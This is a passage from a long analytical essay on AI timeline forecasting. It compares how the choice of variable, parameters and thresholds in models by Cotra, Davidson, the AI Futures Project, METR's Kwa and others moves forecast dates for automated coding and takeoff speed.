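Others answered that longer reasoning gives a limited boost, because it soon costs more than hiring a person, and that the boost is small compared with the many orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and Cotra's anchors. Alexander likewise thinks it was probably too small to be a major cause of the error. A forecaster could also count reasoning as a gain in algorithmic efficiency, in which case Cotra's mistake was in the parameters after all.

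The same reply also objects to the anchors themselves. Averaging several estimates helps if each is a noisy measurement of the same thing, but not if the method that produces them is unsound. The reply cites one estimate, which rests mostly on the nervous systems of nematode worms, as a reason to distrust the rest. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out and that the medium-horizon anchor alone gives almost the same date, though he concedes that this may have been luck.

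### New data in Davidson's model

The date from Davidson's model has also moved a decade earlier without a change of variable. With the settings he chose, the model gave around 2040 for full automation of the economy, a little earlier than his median of 2043. John Crox's 2025 rerun gave about 2030. Crox made two changes, but Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten mentions only the newer growth rates.

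Crox first raised the growth rate of effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to 12-fold, using Epoch AI's measurements. He then lowered the effective compute required for full automation, which was about 10³⁶ FLOP in Davidson's model. He judged that the best AI of 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of the tasks in AI research. Starting from that level, he used Davidson's estimate of how much more effective compute it takes to get from a few percent to 100 percent, and arrived at 2 × 10³² FLOP, 5,000 times less than Davidson's figure.

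The new growth rates alone bring the date forward to late 2034, the new threshold alone to 2032, and both together to late 2028. The growth rates therefore account for three to five years of an 11-year shift, and the threshold for six to eight, depending on which changes first. Crox then allowed for slower growth as the cost of building data centres approached $1 trillion. His scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030.

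The larger part of the shift comes from the share of research that AI could automate, which is less certain than the growth rates. Epoch AI's growth rates come from data on actual models, but Crox found the share hard to establish and considered anything from 1 to 10 percent plausible.

### One method, three sets of forecasters

Forecasters who use the same benchmarks-and-gaps method can get different dates because they judge its inputs differently. For AI 2027, Jurkovic got a median of 2027 for the superhuman coder, Lifland got 2028, and Dan Schwarz and his colleagues at FutureSearch, a forecasting group, got 2032. After they allowed for influences outside the model, their medians were 2028, 2030 and 2033, respectively.

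Everyone roughly agreed on when AI would saturate the benchmark, but they disagreed about how long it would take to close the remaining gaps between the benchmark and an engineer's job.

| Gap | FutureSearch, in months | AI Futures Project, in months | Why FutureSearch expected a longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large programs | 11 | 3 | Changing 20,000 lines of code may need new kinds of training data |
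| Work without ready-made tests | 18.3 | 4.5 | Checking a long project can take as long as doing it |
| Cost and speed | 13.5 | 6.5 | The price of running AI will fall about tenfold a year, not 50-fold |
| Anything else | 14.7 | 4.3 | Teams of agents must set priorities and communicate |

FutureSearch's estimates add up to 57.5 months and the AI Futures Project's to 18.3, a difference of more than three years. The largest disagreement is about work without ready-made tests. Schwarz argues that if a software project takes a person six months, researchers will struggle to train an AI for it in much less than six months, because they have to produce examples of such projects or check the AI's attempts.

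The two groups disagreed about whether a trend existed for very large programs. The AI Futures Project assumed that the amount of code an AI could handle would keep doubling, as the time horizon had. FutureSearch thought that large changes were too different from small ones for such a trend to be reliable. A forecaster can calculate a date from the trend, but without it has to guess how long a research problem will take.

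### Rebuilding the AI 2027 model

With its median settings, AI 2027's time-horizon method put the superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 put the same milestone in December 2031. The group breaks down the five-year shift from the earlier of the two dates:

- about two years because AI helps less with research before the milestone;
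- about one year from new parameter estimates, mostly slower growth in the 80% time horizon;
- about one year because the leading company's computing power and staff grow more slowly;
- about one year because software progress now depends on computing for experiments as well as on researchers' labour.

The two-year shift for research automation has several causes. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would improve twice as fast indefinitely, whereas the new one assumes that further improvements get harder to find. The group also lowered its estimates of how much AI would help before it could replace the coders, and about half of that reduction came from correcting a programming error.

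In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous blogger and computational physicist, exposed the error by running the old model backwards. The result implied that AI research in 2022 had moved at about 0.6 times its normal speed, which would mean AI had slowed researchers down. The model was supposed to raise the speedup from AI smoothly from 1.1 times to 8.5 times, but halfway through it used 3.1 times instead of the 1.9 Lifland had intended. The AI Futures Project paid titotal $500 for the critique.

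Parameters and inputs account for at least two of the five years. Adding experiment compute and allowing for diminishing returns to research were structural changes, so structure accounts for between one and three years. The group does not break the shift down further, but it says these improvements to the model changed its views more than new data did.

### Does each doubling get easier?

Both versions of the model include what the AI Futures Project calls the doubling difficulty growth factor, which sets how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon takes compared with the one before. If the factor is 1, every doubling takes the same amount, and the horizon grows exponentially as effective compute grows. If it is 0.9, as in AI 2027's superexponential case, each doubling takes 10 percent less than the last.

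The table assumes that effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. In AI 2027, Jurkovic's threshold was 10 doublings away and Lifland's was 16.

| Factor | Wait for ten doublings | Wait for 16 doublings | Wait for infinitely many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 0.95 | 36 months | 50 months | 90 months |
| 1 | 45 months | 72 months | No limit |
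| 1.1 | 72 months | 162 months | No limit |

Varying the factor between 0.9 and 1.1 changes the wait for Lifland's threshold from three years to more than 13. The effect can be even larger in the full model, because effective compute grows more slowly when chips and researchers run short, so any extra doublings take longer. Thomas Kwa reports in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* that this factor alone could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

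How far the date moves also depends on the other settings. In December 2025 Kokotajlo found that a pure exponential put the Automated Coder in 2034, five years later than his superexponential. One user of the public version of the model set the factor to 1, which is also exponential, and got 2042. When Kokotajlo had horizons doubling every four months, his exponential date was 2030, so a faster measured trend can offset most of that five-year delay.

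### The dispute over the superexponential curve

titotal's main objection was that the curve makes the measurements almost irrelevant. With a factor below 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited time:

*longest possible wait = first doubling time ÷ (1 − factor)*

In AI 2027's superexponential model, the first doubling of the time horizon takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 0.9 times as long as the one before, so all the doublings together take at most 4.5 ÷ 0.1, or 45 months. This limit doesn't depend on the current time horizon or the threshold. An AI that could only do nanosecond-long tasks would still reach a threshold of a trillion years before the end of 2029. The original model fixed the factor at 0.9 in every superexponential simulation, although few other numbers mattered as much.

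The AI Futures Project replied that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. In its view, how easy a doubling is depends on how capable the AI already is, not on the date. If a 15-minute horizon goes with a doubling time of 4.5 months, a much shorter horizon should go with a longer doubling time. This answers the nanosecond example but makes the forecast depend heavily on the current doubling time. If that is seven months instead of 4.5, the longest possible wait rises from 45 months to 70.

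The group gives two reasons to expect superexponential growth. The first, from Lifland, is that an AI better than people at every task would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible with a finite amount of compute, growth must eventually become faster than exponential. The second is that very long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that can handle a 1,000-year project has probably learned most of what a 2,000-year project requires, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take a lot of separate knowledge.

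A reader objected on the AI Futures Project's blog that even a godlike AI is a finite system, so its time horizon might grow from 10 years to 10,000 but would always be finite. The group agreed that exponential growth is generally much more common but defended superexponential growth for METR's trend. Part of the disagreement is about whether a time horizon measures how hard a task is in itself or how an AI compares with people. Some tasks will always be too hard in the first sense, but if the comparison is with people, an AI that matches or beats them at every task length has an unlimited horizon.

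titotal also doubts that such an AI could improve as fast as the curve requires. Near the end, the horizon goes from 1,000 to 10,000 work-years in about five weeks. A model that succeeds at perhaps 40 percent of 10,000-year tasks would have a successor that succeeds at 80 percent five weeks later, although its developer's chips, data and staff had barely changed. AI's help with research can't be the cause, because the model counts that separately.

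The argument from infinite horizons is reasonable, but it shows only that the curve steepens eventually, not that the steepening has begun or that each doubling takes 8 or 10 percent less compute than the last. Lifland's intuition was that the steepening would become substantial at task lengths between a few weeks and a few months. His current estimate of the factor, 0.92, comes from such intuitions and from checking which values fit past data, which a factor of 0.7, for example, fits badly.

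METR's data can't yet settle the question. To show how little they constrain a forecast, titotal drew six curves that each arguably fit them, without endorsing any. The two fastest reached Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2026. METR's long-run exponential reached it in 2031 and Lifland's threshold in 2035, and a curve that levelled off at ten hours never reached either. The two fastest have since proved wrong, because the 80% time horizon was only about three hours in May 2026. One of them was AI 2027's superexponential curve, with the overstated speedup from AI research included.

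That failure is weak evidence about the factor. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon doubled about 3.6 times. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and AI research doesn't speed up progress, that many doublings take 14 months at a factor of 0.9 and 16 months at a factor of 1. METR's margins of error are too wide to detect a two-month difference. By the sixteenth doubling, the two factors give dates almost three years apart, so the factor has its largest effect on the part of the forecast that nobody can check yet.

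### Is the factor a parameter or part of the variable?

The doubling difficulty growth factor is a parameter by the usual definition, since a forecaster can change it without changing anything else in the model. Under that definition, Kwa's 21-year range would be strong evidence that parameters can matter more than the choice of variable.

The factor has a wide plausible range partly because the variable is the time horizon. The main argument for a value below 1 is that an AI can have an infinite time horizon, and few other variables allow this. AI revenue, for example, can't exceed the size of the economy. The AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, and doesn't expect every measure of AI's abilities to grow superexponentially. Forecasters who extrapolate the index have no comparable reason to set the factor below 1,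 although they still have to find a threshold.

Kwa similarly suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the factor, and thinks rough estimates of a more direct measure, such as the speedup from AI, could give much narrower ranges. For this reason, he left the time horizon out of his own model. Not everyone agrees that speedup is easier to measure. In Kokotajlo's calculation, varying current coding uplift across its plausible values moved the date by 31 months, even with the threshold and doubling time fixed.

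Changing the variable wouldn't fully remove the problem, because any growth curve can bend. Erdil's 30 percent slowdown with each doubling of NVIDIA's revenue is the same kind of number as the AI Futures Project's factor, except that it applies to calendar time instead of effective compute. It moved the date about as far, from 7.6 years away to 28. Different values seem natural for the two variables, because people who extrapolate time horizons have an argument that doublings get easier, while those who extrapolate revenue can cite the history of other industries to argue that doublings get slower.

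The effective horizon length in Cotra's model also makes it hard to separate the effect of a parameter from the effect of the choice of variable. Changing it can move her date by 20 years, but her model needs it only because she had to convert a brain's computing power into a training requirement. When two forecasts both use her method, those 20 years are attributed to the parameter. A forecast that extrapolates revenue has no effective horizon, so comparing it with hers counts the same 20 years of uncertainty as part of the effect of changing the variable.

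## How far do dates move when only the variable changes?

The opposite experiment keeps the model and the milestone fixed and changes the variable. Erdil did this informally when he compared revenue with the labour share, but he had no model connecting the two. The AI Futures Project came closer to a controlled test in August 2026, when it used one model to forecast the arrival of the Automated Coder three times, from the time horizon, coding uplift and revenue.

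### One model, three ways to set the threshold

In the group's model, the Automated Coder arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level. The three versions differ only in how they estimate that level:

- With the time horizon, the forecaster guesses how long a task an Automated Coder could complete. The model works out how much effective compute that horizon requires.
- With revenue, the forecaster guesses how much the leading AI developer will be earning when the Automated Coder has just arrived. A curve fitted to past revenue and index scores converts this into a level of capability.
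- With coding uplift, the forecaster estimates today's uplift and how fast it is growing. These two numbers fix a curve for the share of coding tasks that AI can do at each level of effective compute, and the model reads off the level at which AI can do them all.

The rest of the model stays the same, including the growth in chips and staff and the speedup from AI research, so two versions give the same date whenever they imply the same required effective compute.

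The group gives uplift the most weight, partly because uplift has a clearer threshold and partly because the group's members think its growth with effective compute is closer to exponential than the time horizon's. The time horizon is easier to measure, and revenue is the least direct guide to coding ability. A reader quoting the model's website on the AI Futures Project's blog said the uplift version makes up about half of Kokotajlo's forecast.

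### The coding uplift rule

The AI Futures Project also offers a rule that needs no computer model. With Kokotajlo's estimates, uplift minus one doubles every five months and the Automated Coder arrives around May 2028.

The five-month doubling time comes partly from surveys of Anthropic's staff. In September 2025, the median estimate of uplift among 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool was 1.25x. By April 2026, when staff had Claude Mythos Preview, the average estimate was 4x. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold in seven months, doubling about every two months. The group considered this too fast because Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Correcting for that gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then chose five months because Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, had the impression that growth was slower.

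Staff may overestimate how much AI helps them, but this affects the doubling time only if the exaggeration changes over time. If they always report twice the true gain, the gain still doubles at the same rate. An error in only the early survey matters more, because the gain was so small then. If the true uplift in September 2025 had been 1.5x, and April's was still 4x, the doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of two, before the correction for Mythos Preview.

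Kokotajlo's threshold is also a judgement. The full model puts uplift at 32x when the Automated Coder arrives. He lowered this to 20x because the model doesn't account for the fact that companies can already use AI for tasks it does less efficiently than people. In the table, only one of his estimates changes at a time.

| Estimate changed | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
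| Threshold of 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of two months, as in the uncorrected surveys | 8.5 months | Spring 2027 |

Records of finished work can be used to check the surveys. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each contributor's daily work on OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool whose code is public, would have taken an engineer without AI. The quarterly results up to June 2026 suggest that AI's uplift is rising. Epoch AI cautions that they are not causal evidence, because nobody measured how long engineers would have taken without AI and the models' estimates are noisy.

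A more basic objection is that a large speedup may not mean that AI is close to replacing anyone. If AI does its share of the work instantly and makes programmers 20 times as fast, people still do a twentieth of the original work. A company that dismissed them would need AI to do that twentieth too. One reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that evidence of AI working alone should therefore count for much more than evidence of speedup. Someone replied that AI is already taking over coding gradually, so speedup fairly measures how far the process has gone.

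The reader later concluded that the error could be in either direction. Managers might start giving whole projects to AI well before programmers reach 32x, or the best programmers might pass 32x before any manager is ready to do without them. So a threshold of 20x is easier to justify than a task length, but it still depends on how hard the last few tasks are.

### Why the three dates agree

The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave "basically the same answer". He had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied, and the agreement made him slightly more confident. According to the reader who quoted the website, the median of his uplift version was October 2027. That is seven months earlier than the simple rule's date, probably because in the full model AI speeds up research and uplift grows faster as the last coding tasks become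 automatable.

The agreement is less surprising than it sounds, because variables that grow this fast give similar dates across a wide range of thresholds. Anthropic's revenue was about $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. If it grows sixfold a year, the middle of the group's range, a threshold of about $1.6 trillion a year would match the uplift rule's date of May 2028. But any threshold between $270 billion and $9.7 trillion, a 36-fold range, would give a date within a year of that.

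Extrapolating the time horizon gives about the same date as extrapolating uplift only if the horizon's growth speeds up. In spring 2026, the best 80 percent time horizon was about three hours. Reaching Kokotajlo's earlier threshold of one work-year would take 9.4 doublings, which is a little over three years at four months per doubling. That puts the Automated Coder in mid-2029, about a year later than the uplift rule does. In the group's full model, where growth in chips and staff eventually slows, Kokotajlo's April date was 2030 if the horizon grows exponentially. Forecasters who reject superexponential growth may find that switching from time horizon to uplift moves their date by one to three years, even though it barely moves Kokotajlo's.

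The guesses may not be independent. Kokotajlo has forecast this event for years, so he may have pictured a single year in which it happens, with a certain uplift, task length and revenue. Lifland had also seen the results of the simple uplift rule before he set his uplift parameters. In a stronger test, a different group would set each threshold without knowing the other groups' answers.

Even so, the test provides some evidence that the choice among these three variables matters little compared with the uncertainty about each one. With the variable fixed, Kokotajlo's uplift version still has a range of four and a half years. As quoted on the blog, it gives a 10 percent chance of an Automated Coder by November 2026 and a 90 percent chance by May 2031.

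Different forecasters using the same model also disagree. With Brendan Halstead's parameters and all three variables combined, the model gives a 70 percent chance by January 2030 and nearly 90 percent by January 2035. Kokotajlo's uplift version reaches 90 percent more than three years earlier, though it would be fairer to compare his combined forecast. Halstead thought his own results were too confident and lowered them to 60 and 80 percent, partly to allow for unknown obstacles.

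Kokotajlo also moved his forecast one month earlier because the pace of events relative to AI 2027 pointed to mid-2027, or to early 2028 on a slower estimate of that pace. This comparison adds little independent support because he helped write the scenario and choose its dates.

New evidence has since moved the group's dates more than the choice of variable did. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, describes another forecast that the AI Futures Project issued after METR's investigation of Anthropic in November. He disagrees with the group and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, which implies that the group puts it above. In August, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone was December 2028, according to the reader's comment. If he shares the group's new view, his median has moved about a year earlier in roughly three months.

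### Forecasting the share of research that AI can do

Thomas Kwa had already dropped the time horizon from a forecast in February 2026. In his research note for METR, the variable is the share of AI research and development tasks that AI can do, and the milestone is a share of 99 percent. He wanted something easier to understand than the AI Futures Project's model, which has 33 parameters. His has eight and two main equations:

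*growth of S per year = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)*

*f = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ (C × S))^v)*

C is computing power and S is the efficiency of algorithms, so C × S is effective compute. L is the number of human researchers, f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of all tasks.

The first equation gives the rate at which algorithms improve. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so if AI does three quarters of them, the same staff have four times as much labour for each remaining task. The exponents α and ζ set how much progress speeds up with extra labour and compute, and β sets how quickly further improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, the share of tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Better algorithms raise that share, which frees people to improve the algorithms faster.

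| What Kwa had to set | His assumption |
|---|---|
| Growth of algorithmic efficiency in January 2026 | Fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks that AI could do in January 2026 | 25 to 50 percent |
| Slowness of automation, 1 ÷ v | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further improvements, β | 0.3 to 1 |
| Combined returns to labour and computing, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of those returns, α ÷ (α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
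| Human researchers | Double every year until 2029, then grow 10 percent a year |
| Computing power | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

The middle of each range gives a rough check on the result. If AI could do 37.5 percent of tasks in January 2026, it could do 0.6 tasks for every one it couldn't. At 99 percent, it can do 99 for every one it can't, a ratio 165 times as high. With a slowness of 2.85, effective compute has to grow by a factor of 165^2.85, or about 2 million. If algorithms improve fivefold and computing power grows 2.6-fold each year, effective compute grows 13-fold a year. The required growth then takes 5.7 years, and AI reaches 99 percent in autumn 2031. Kwa's simulations, which let all these rates change, give a median of 2032.

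With the same starting share and growth rate, raising the slowness from 1.5 to 4.2 moves the date from the end of 2028 to spring 2034. In Kwa's sensitivity analysis, this parameter and β affected the date most. The division between labour and computing made little difference because both grow so quickly. The date fell after 2036 only if automation was slow and improvements got harder quickly.

Kwa's date is close to those from the AI Futures Project's December 2025 model, which put the Automated Coder at late 2030 with Lifland's parameters. But Kwa changed much more than the variable. His milestone covers all of AI research, including the judgement needed to choose good experiments, whereas an Automated Coder only has to write code. He also ruled out superexponential growth in the time horizon, assumed that AI never quite does every task, and treated every task as essential. These choices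 make his date later, but he also assumed that computing power can more easily substitute for labour, which makes it earlier. The dates may therefore be close because these changes cancel out.

The new variable had a clearer effect on the range of dates. Kwa's model has no equivalent of the doubling difficulty growth factor, which could move the AI Futures Project's date by 21 years. Most of his 40 sample simulations reach 99 percent by the early to mid-2030s.

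### Is uplift easier to measure than a time horizon?

Lifland replied that the model seemed implausibly confident about 99 percent automation before 2040. He also doubted that measurements of uplift would narrow the range much. Forecasters using a time horizon have to guess how its growth will change, but in early 2026 those using uplift did not even know its current value.

Kwa answered that rough estimates of uplift already count against very late dates. In his model, AI that makes staff 1.6 times as productive is doing 37.5 percent of the tasks. If it did at most 20 percent a year earlier, its share is rising steeply. If that rise continued as effective compute grew, AI would automate nearly all AI research before about 2045, even if doublings of the time horizon never got easier. Lifland thought there was too little evidence about current uplift or the shape of its trend to support this.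 After talking, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better measure by the end of 2026.

They also had to clarify what the number measured. Kwa had taken 1.6x from the AI Futures Project's website, and Lifland told him it should have been 1.8x. Both figures described the effect of having more engineers, not how much faster a project would finish. In the group's model at the time, the speedup was the square root of that figure, so 1.8x as many engineers would finish the work about 1.34 times as fast. A forecaster who confused the two would start with a gain of 0.8 instead of 0.34. If the gain doubles every five months, the resulting forecast would be about six months too early.

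When the AI Futures Project adopted uplift in August, its evidence was mostly staff surveys and researchers' impressions, so Lifland's doubt about measurement still applied.

### Extending the time horizon by compute instead of by year

A forecaster can also keep the time horizon and change what it is plotted against. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) plotted it against the computing power used for research and training, because they doubted that computing power could keep growing at recent rates through 2030. The AI Futures Project's model similarly relates the time horizon to effective compute, but also lets AI labour speed up research.

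Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithms improve when companies use more computing power for experiments. Since computing power and the time horizon have both grown exponentially, they derive a simple rule:

*future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)*

Growth here means the rate on a logarithmic scale. If computing power starts to take twice as long to double, the time horizon does too, so its doubling time goes from seven months to 14.

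A test of part of this theory used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The theory predicts that the logarithm of the time horizon rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at the same slope in both families. One shared slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within each family and benchmark, and 95 percent after a correction for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. This support is limited because most of the time horizons were estimated from benchmark scores and the curve flattened slightly for the largest models.

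Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computing up to 2030, as reported by The Information. On these projections, OpenAI's computing power grows at close to the past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. A 50 percent time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as the simple trend suggests. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years.

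A slowdown delays harder thresholds more because more of their doublings come after it. Suppose each doubling takes seven months before 2028 and 14 months afterwards. A threshold that still needs three doublings when the slowdown begins arrives 21 months late, while one that needs ten arrives almost six years late.

Extrapolating the horizon against compute gives the same date as extrapolating it against calendar time if compute keeps growing at its past rate. The seven-year difference comes from combining the compute trend with a forecast that compute growth will slow.

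The result also rests on the assumption that computing power, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI systems doing research improve AI ever faster without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little. If growth in computing halves while OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, growth in the time horizon falls by about 45 percent instead of 50. But AI could make research labour grow far faster than that. If that labour speeds up progress as much as the AI Futures Project expects, it could offset much of the slowdown.

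The opposite error is also possible. If the flattening among the largest models is real, each doubling of the horizon needs more compute than the last, and the delay to a one-week horizon at 50 percent reliability grows from two years to seven.

Evidence since 2025 favours shorter delays. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, rather than the long-run seven, the 50 percent horizon reaches one work-month in about May 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. METR also found an acceleration at Anthropic that faster growth in training compute didn't cause, which suggests that progress may already depend less closely on compute, at least at one company. The delay could still be large for thresholds such as 100 work-years, which remain many doublings away in 2028.

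### Counting years or counting effort

The choice of variable can matter even when the forecaster uses almost no information about AI's abilities. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors estimates the probability of artificial general intelligence mainly from how long people have tried and failed to build it. The method treats progress as a series of trials. A forecaster chooses when the trials began, how likely the first was to succeed and what counts as one trial, which could be a year, some amount of researchers' work or an increase in computing power. Each failure lowers the estimated chance that the next trial will succeed:

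*chance of success in the next m trials = m ÷ (1/p + n + m − 1)*

Here p is the chance that the first trial succeeds, and n is the number of failures so far. Suppose a forecaster in 2020 counts calendar years from 1956, when AI research became a field, and gives the first year a 1 in 300 chance of success. After 64 failures, the chance of success in the 16 years to 2036 is 16 ÷ 379, or about 4 percent.

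Counting research effort gives a higher probability if effort is growing faster than before. Suppose the forecaster chooses units so that 64 trials had again passed by 2020. If research speeds up enough to fit 32 trials into the next 16 years, the chance is 8 percent. If she counts computing power instead and expects 64 trials, the chance is 15 percent. These trial counts are only illustrations, but three people using the same formula and starting probability could get answers that differ almost fourfold.

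However, the starting probability does not have to stay the same when the variable changes. A 1 in 300 chance for one year of research is no reason to expect the same chance for one step in computing power. If the forecaster who counts computing power starts from 1 in 1,000 instead, her answer falls from 15 percent to about 6 percent, close to the answer from calendar years.

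## Does the variable also decide how fast takeoff looks?

The same advance in AI can look steady, slowing or explosive, depending on which variable is graphed. Forecasters who extend different variables tend to measure takeoff speed in different units, so part of their disagreement disappears once they convert to a common unit. The rest is about feedback, meaning how much faster AI will improve once it does AI research itself.

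### Three ways to measure speed

In 2018 Christiano proposed testing for "slow takeoff" with economic statistics, by checking whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19 percent a year. Christiano argued that before anyone builds AI powerful enough to double output in a year, someone will build weaker AI that raises growth to perhaps 50 percent, and he thought the weaker AI would probably come years earlier.

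In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measured AI's abilities instead. He counted the years from when AI could readily automate 20 percent of the world's cognitive tasks to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that companies would profit from automating a task and could do so within a year. Davidson weighted each task by what people earned from it in 2020, and counted it only if there was enough computing power to replace everyone doing it. He conceded that starting at 20 percent was fairly arbitrary, but AI might reach 5 percent through one or two successes such as driving, and by 50 percent it might already have transformed the economy.

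The AI Futures Project measures the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. It defines superintelligence as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

These periods start and end at different moments, and only Christiano's depends on how fast the economy grows. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

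### One trajectory in several units

A worked example shows how much the unit can matter. Suppose effective compute grows 13-fold every year, and the share of AI research tasks that AI can do follows the S-shaped rule from Thomas Kwa's METR model, with a slowness of 2.5. There is no feedback, so compute keeps growing at the same rate however much research AI does. If people's time is the only constraint and they work only on the tasks AI can't do, then:

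*research speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − share of tasks AI can do) = 1 + 13^(t ÷ 2.5)*

Here t is the number of years since AI could do half the tasks. The index column assumes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keeps rising by 15 points a year.

| Years since AI could do half the tasks | Effective compute | ECI points gained | Share of tasks AI can do | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% | 2 |
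| 2.1 | 243 | 32 | 90% | 10 |
| 4.5 | about 98,000 | 67 | 99% | 100 |
| 6.7 | about 32 million | 101 | 99.9% | 1,000 |

The same AI's progress looks different depending on which variable is plotted. The index rises in a straight line. The share of tasks automated rises by 40 percentage points in the first two years but by only nine in the next slightly more than two years, so automation looks rapid and then seems to run out. The research speed-up rises by 8, then by 90, then by 900.

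World output would barely change if AI automated only its own research. Jones and Tonetti calculate that American output would rise by just 2 percent if infinitely productive AI took over every task in software. Christiano's test would therefore show no takeoff, at least until people used the improved AI elsewhere.

The length of the takeoff also depends on the chosen start and end points. One measure that Davidson considered runs from when AI doubles the output of people's cognitive work to when it multiplies that output by ten, which takes 2.1 years here. Going from 20 to 99 percent of tasks takes 5.8 years. AI never reaches 100 percent, because an S-shaped curve of this kind approaches its ceiling without reaching it.

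The table's last column measures research labour, not how fast algorithms improve. If progress rises with labour to the power 0.2, which is near the middle of Kwa's range, a 100-fold speed-up in labour makes algorithms improve about 2.5 times as fast, and a company could truthfully report either number.

### Davidson's compute-centric model

Davidson's model adds the feedback that the example leaves out. Like Cotra, he assumed that enough effective compute would produce human-level AI. He then asked how much less an AI would need to do only 20 percent of cognitive tasks. The duration of takeoff is roughly this gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it.

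His best guess was that full automation takes 10,000 times as much effective compute, or 10³⁶ FLOP with 2020 algorithms against 10³² for the weaker AI. The evidence for that number is thin and points in different directions:

- GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2. Davidson guessed that two more improvements of that size might cross the gap, which makes it about 100,000-fold.
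- People with brains 10 percent larger score about 5 IQ points higher. Stretched very far, this relationship suggests a gap of only about 100-fold.
- AI might learn the easiest fifth of tasks from practice lasting seconds but need months-long practice for the rest, in which case the gap exceeds 100,000-fold.

He considered anything from tenfold to 100-million-fold plausible.

Takeoff speed depends on the same three trends as in Cotra's model: spending, chip prices and algorithms. Davidson expected spending to jump once investors and governments realised what AI was worth. Developers could then quickly give a single training run a much larger share of the world's chips, until that share reached a limit. In a simple calculation, effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first and 2.5-fold later, enough to cross the gap in eight years.

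| Version of the forecast | Years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with rising investment but no automation of research | 8 |
| Full model without automation | about 12 |
| Full model with automation | about 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | about 3 |

Takeoff is slower at first in the full model than in the simple calculation because the full model includes more bottlenecks. Automation then makes it about two and a half times as fast. Davidson estimated that when AI performs half of research tasks, annual research output rises two- to eightfold. Faster research improves chips and algorithms, and higher economic output pays for bigger training runs.

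The simulations produce even faster takeoffs, partly because Davidson excluded cases implying that AI could already automate more than 1 percent of the economy, which tended to remove the largest gaps. He also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. His 80 percent range was 0.8 to 12.5 years.

Much of the takeoff speed in Davidson's forecast came from assumptions that are now out of date. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as in the worked example, it crosses a 10,000-fold gap in 3.6 years without help from AI. If growth continues at today's rates for that long, a forecaster can therefore expect a fast takeoff by Davidson's measure even while believing that feedback is weak.

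For a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation forward, because AI becomes useful for research earlier. Davidson's post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates from the model that shortening takeoff by two years delays full automation by three.

### The same simulations in three units

Davidson also recorded how long several quantities took to double in the years before AI could automate everything. The table gives the medians.

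| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 3.1 years | 2.7 years | 1.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.9 years | 2.4 years | 1.2 years | 0.2 years |
| World output | 21.1 years | 8.4 years | 2.4 years | 0.7 years |

In this model, algorithmic progress speeds up only slightly between ten and five years before full automation, while growth in world output rises from about 3 to nearly 9 percent a year. Someone watching output would therefore notice takeoff years earlier than someone watching algorithms. The order is probably reversed in the real world, because the model assumes that companies adopt AI without delay. Davidson thought its growth rates for output were too high for this reason.

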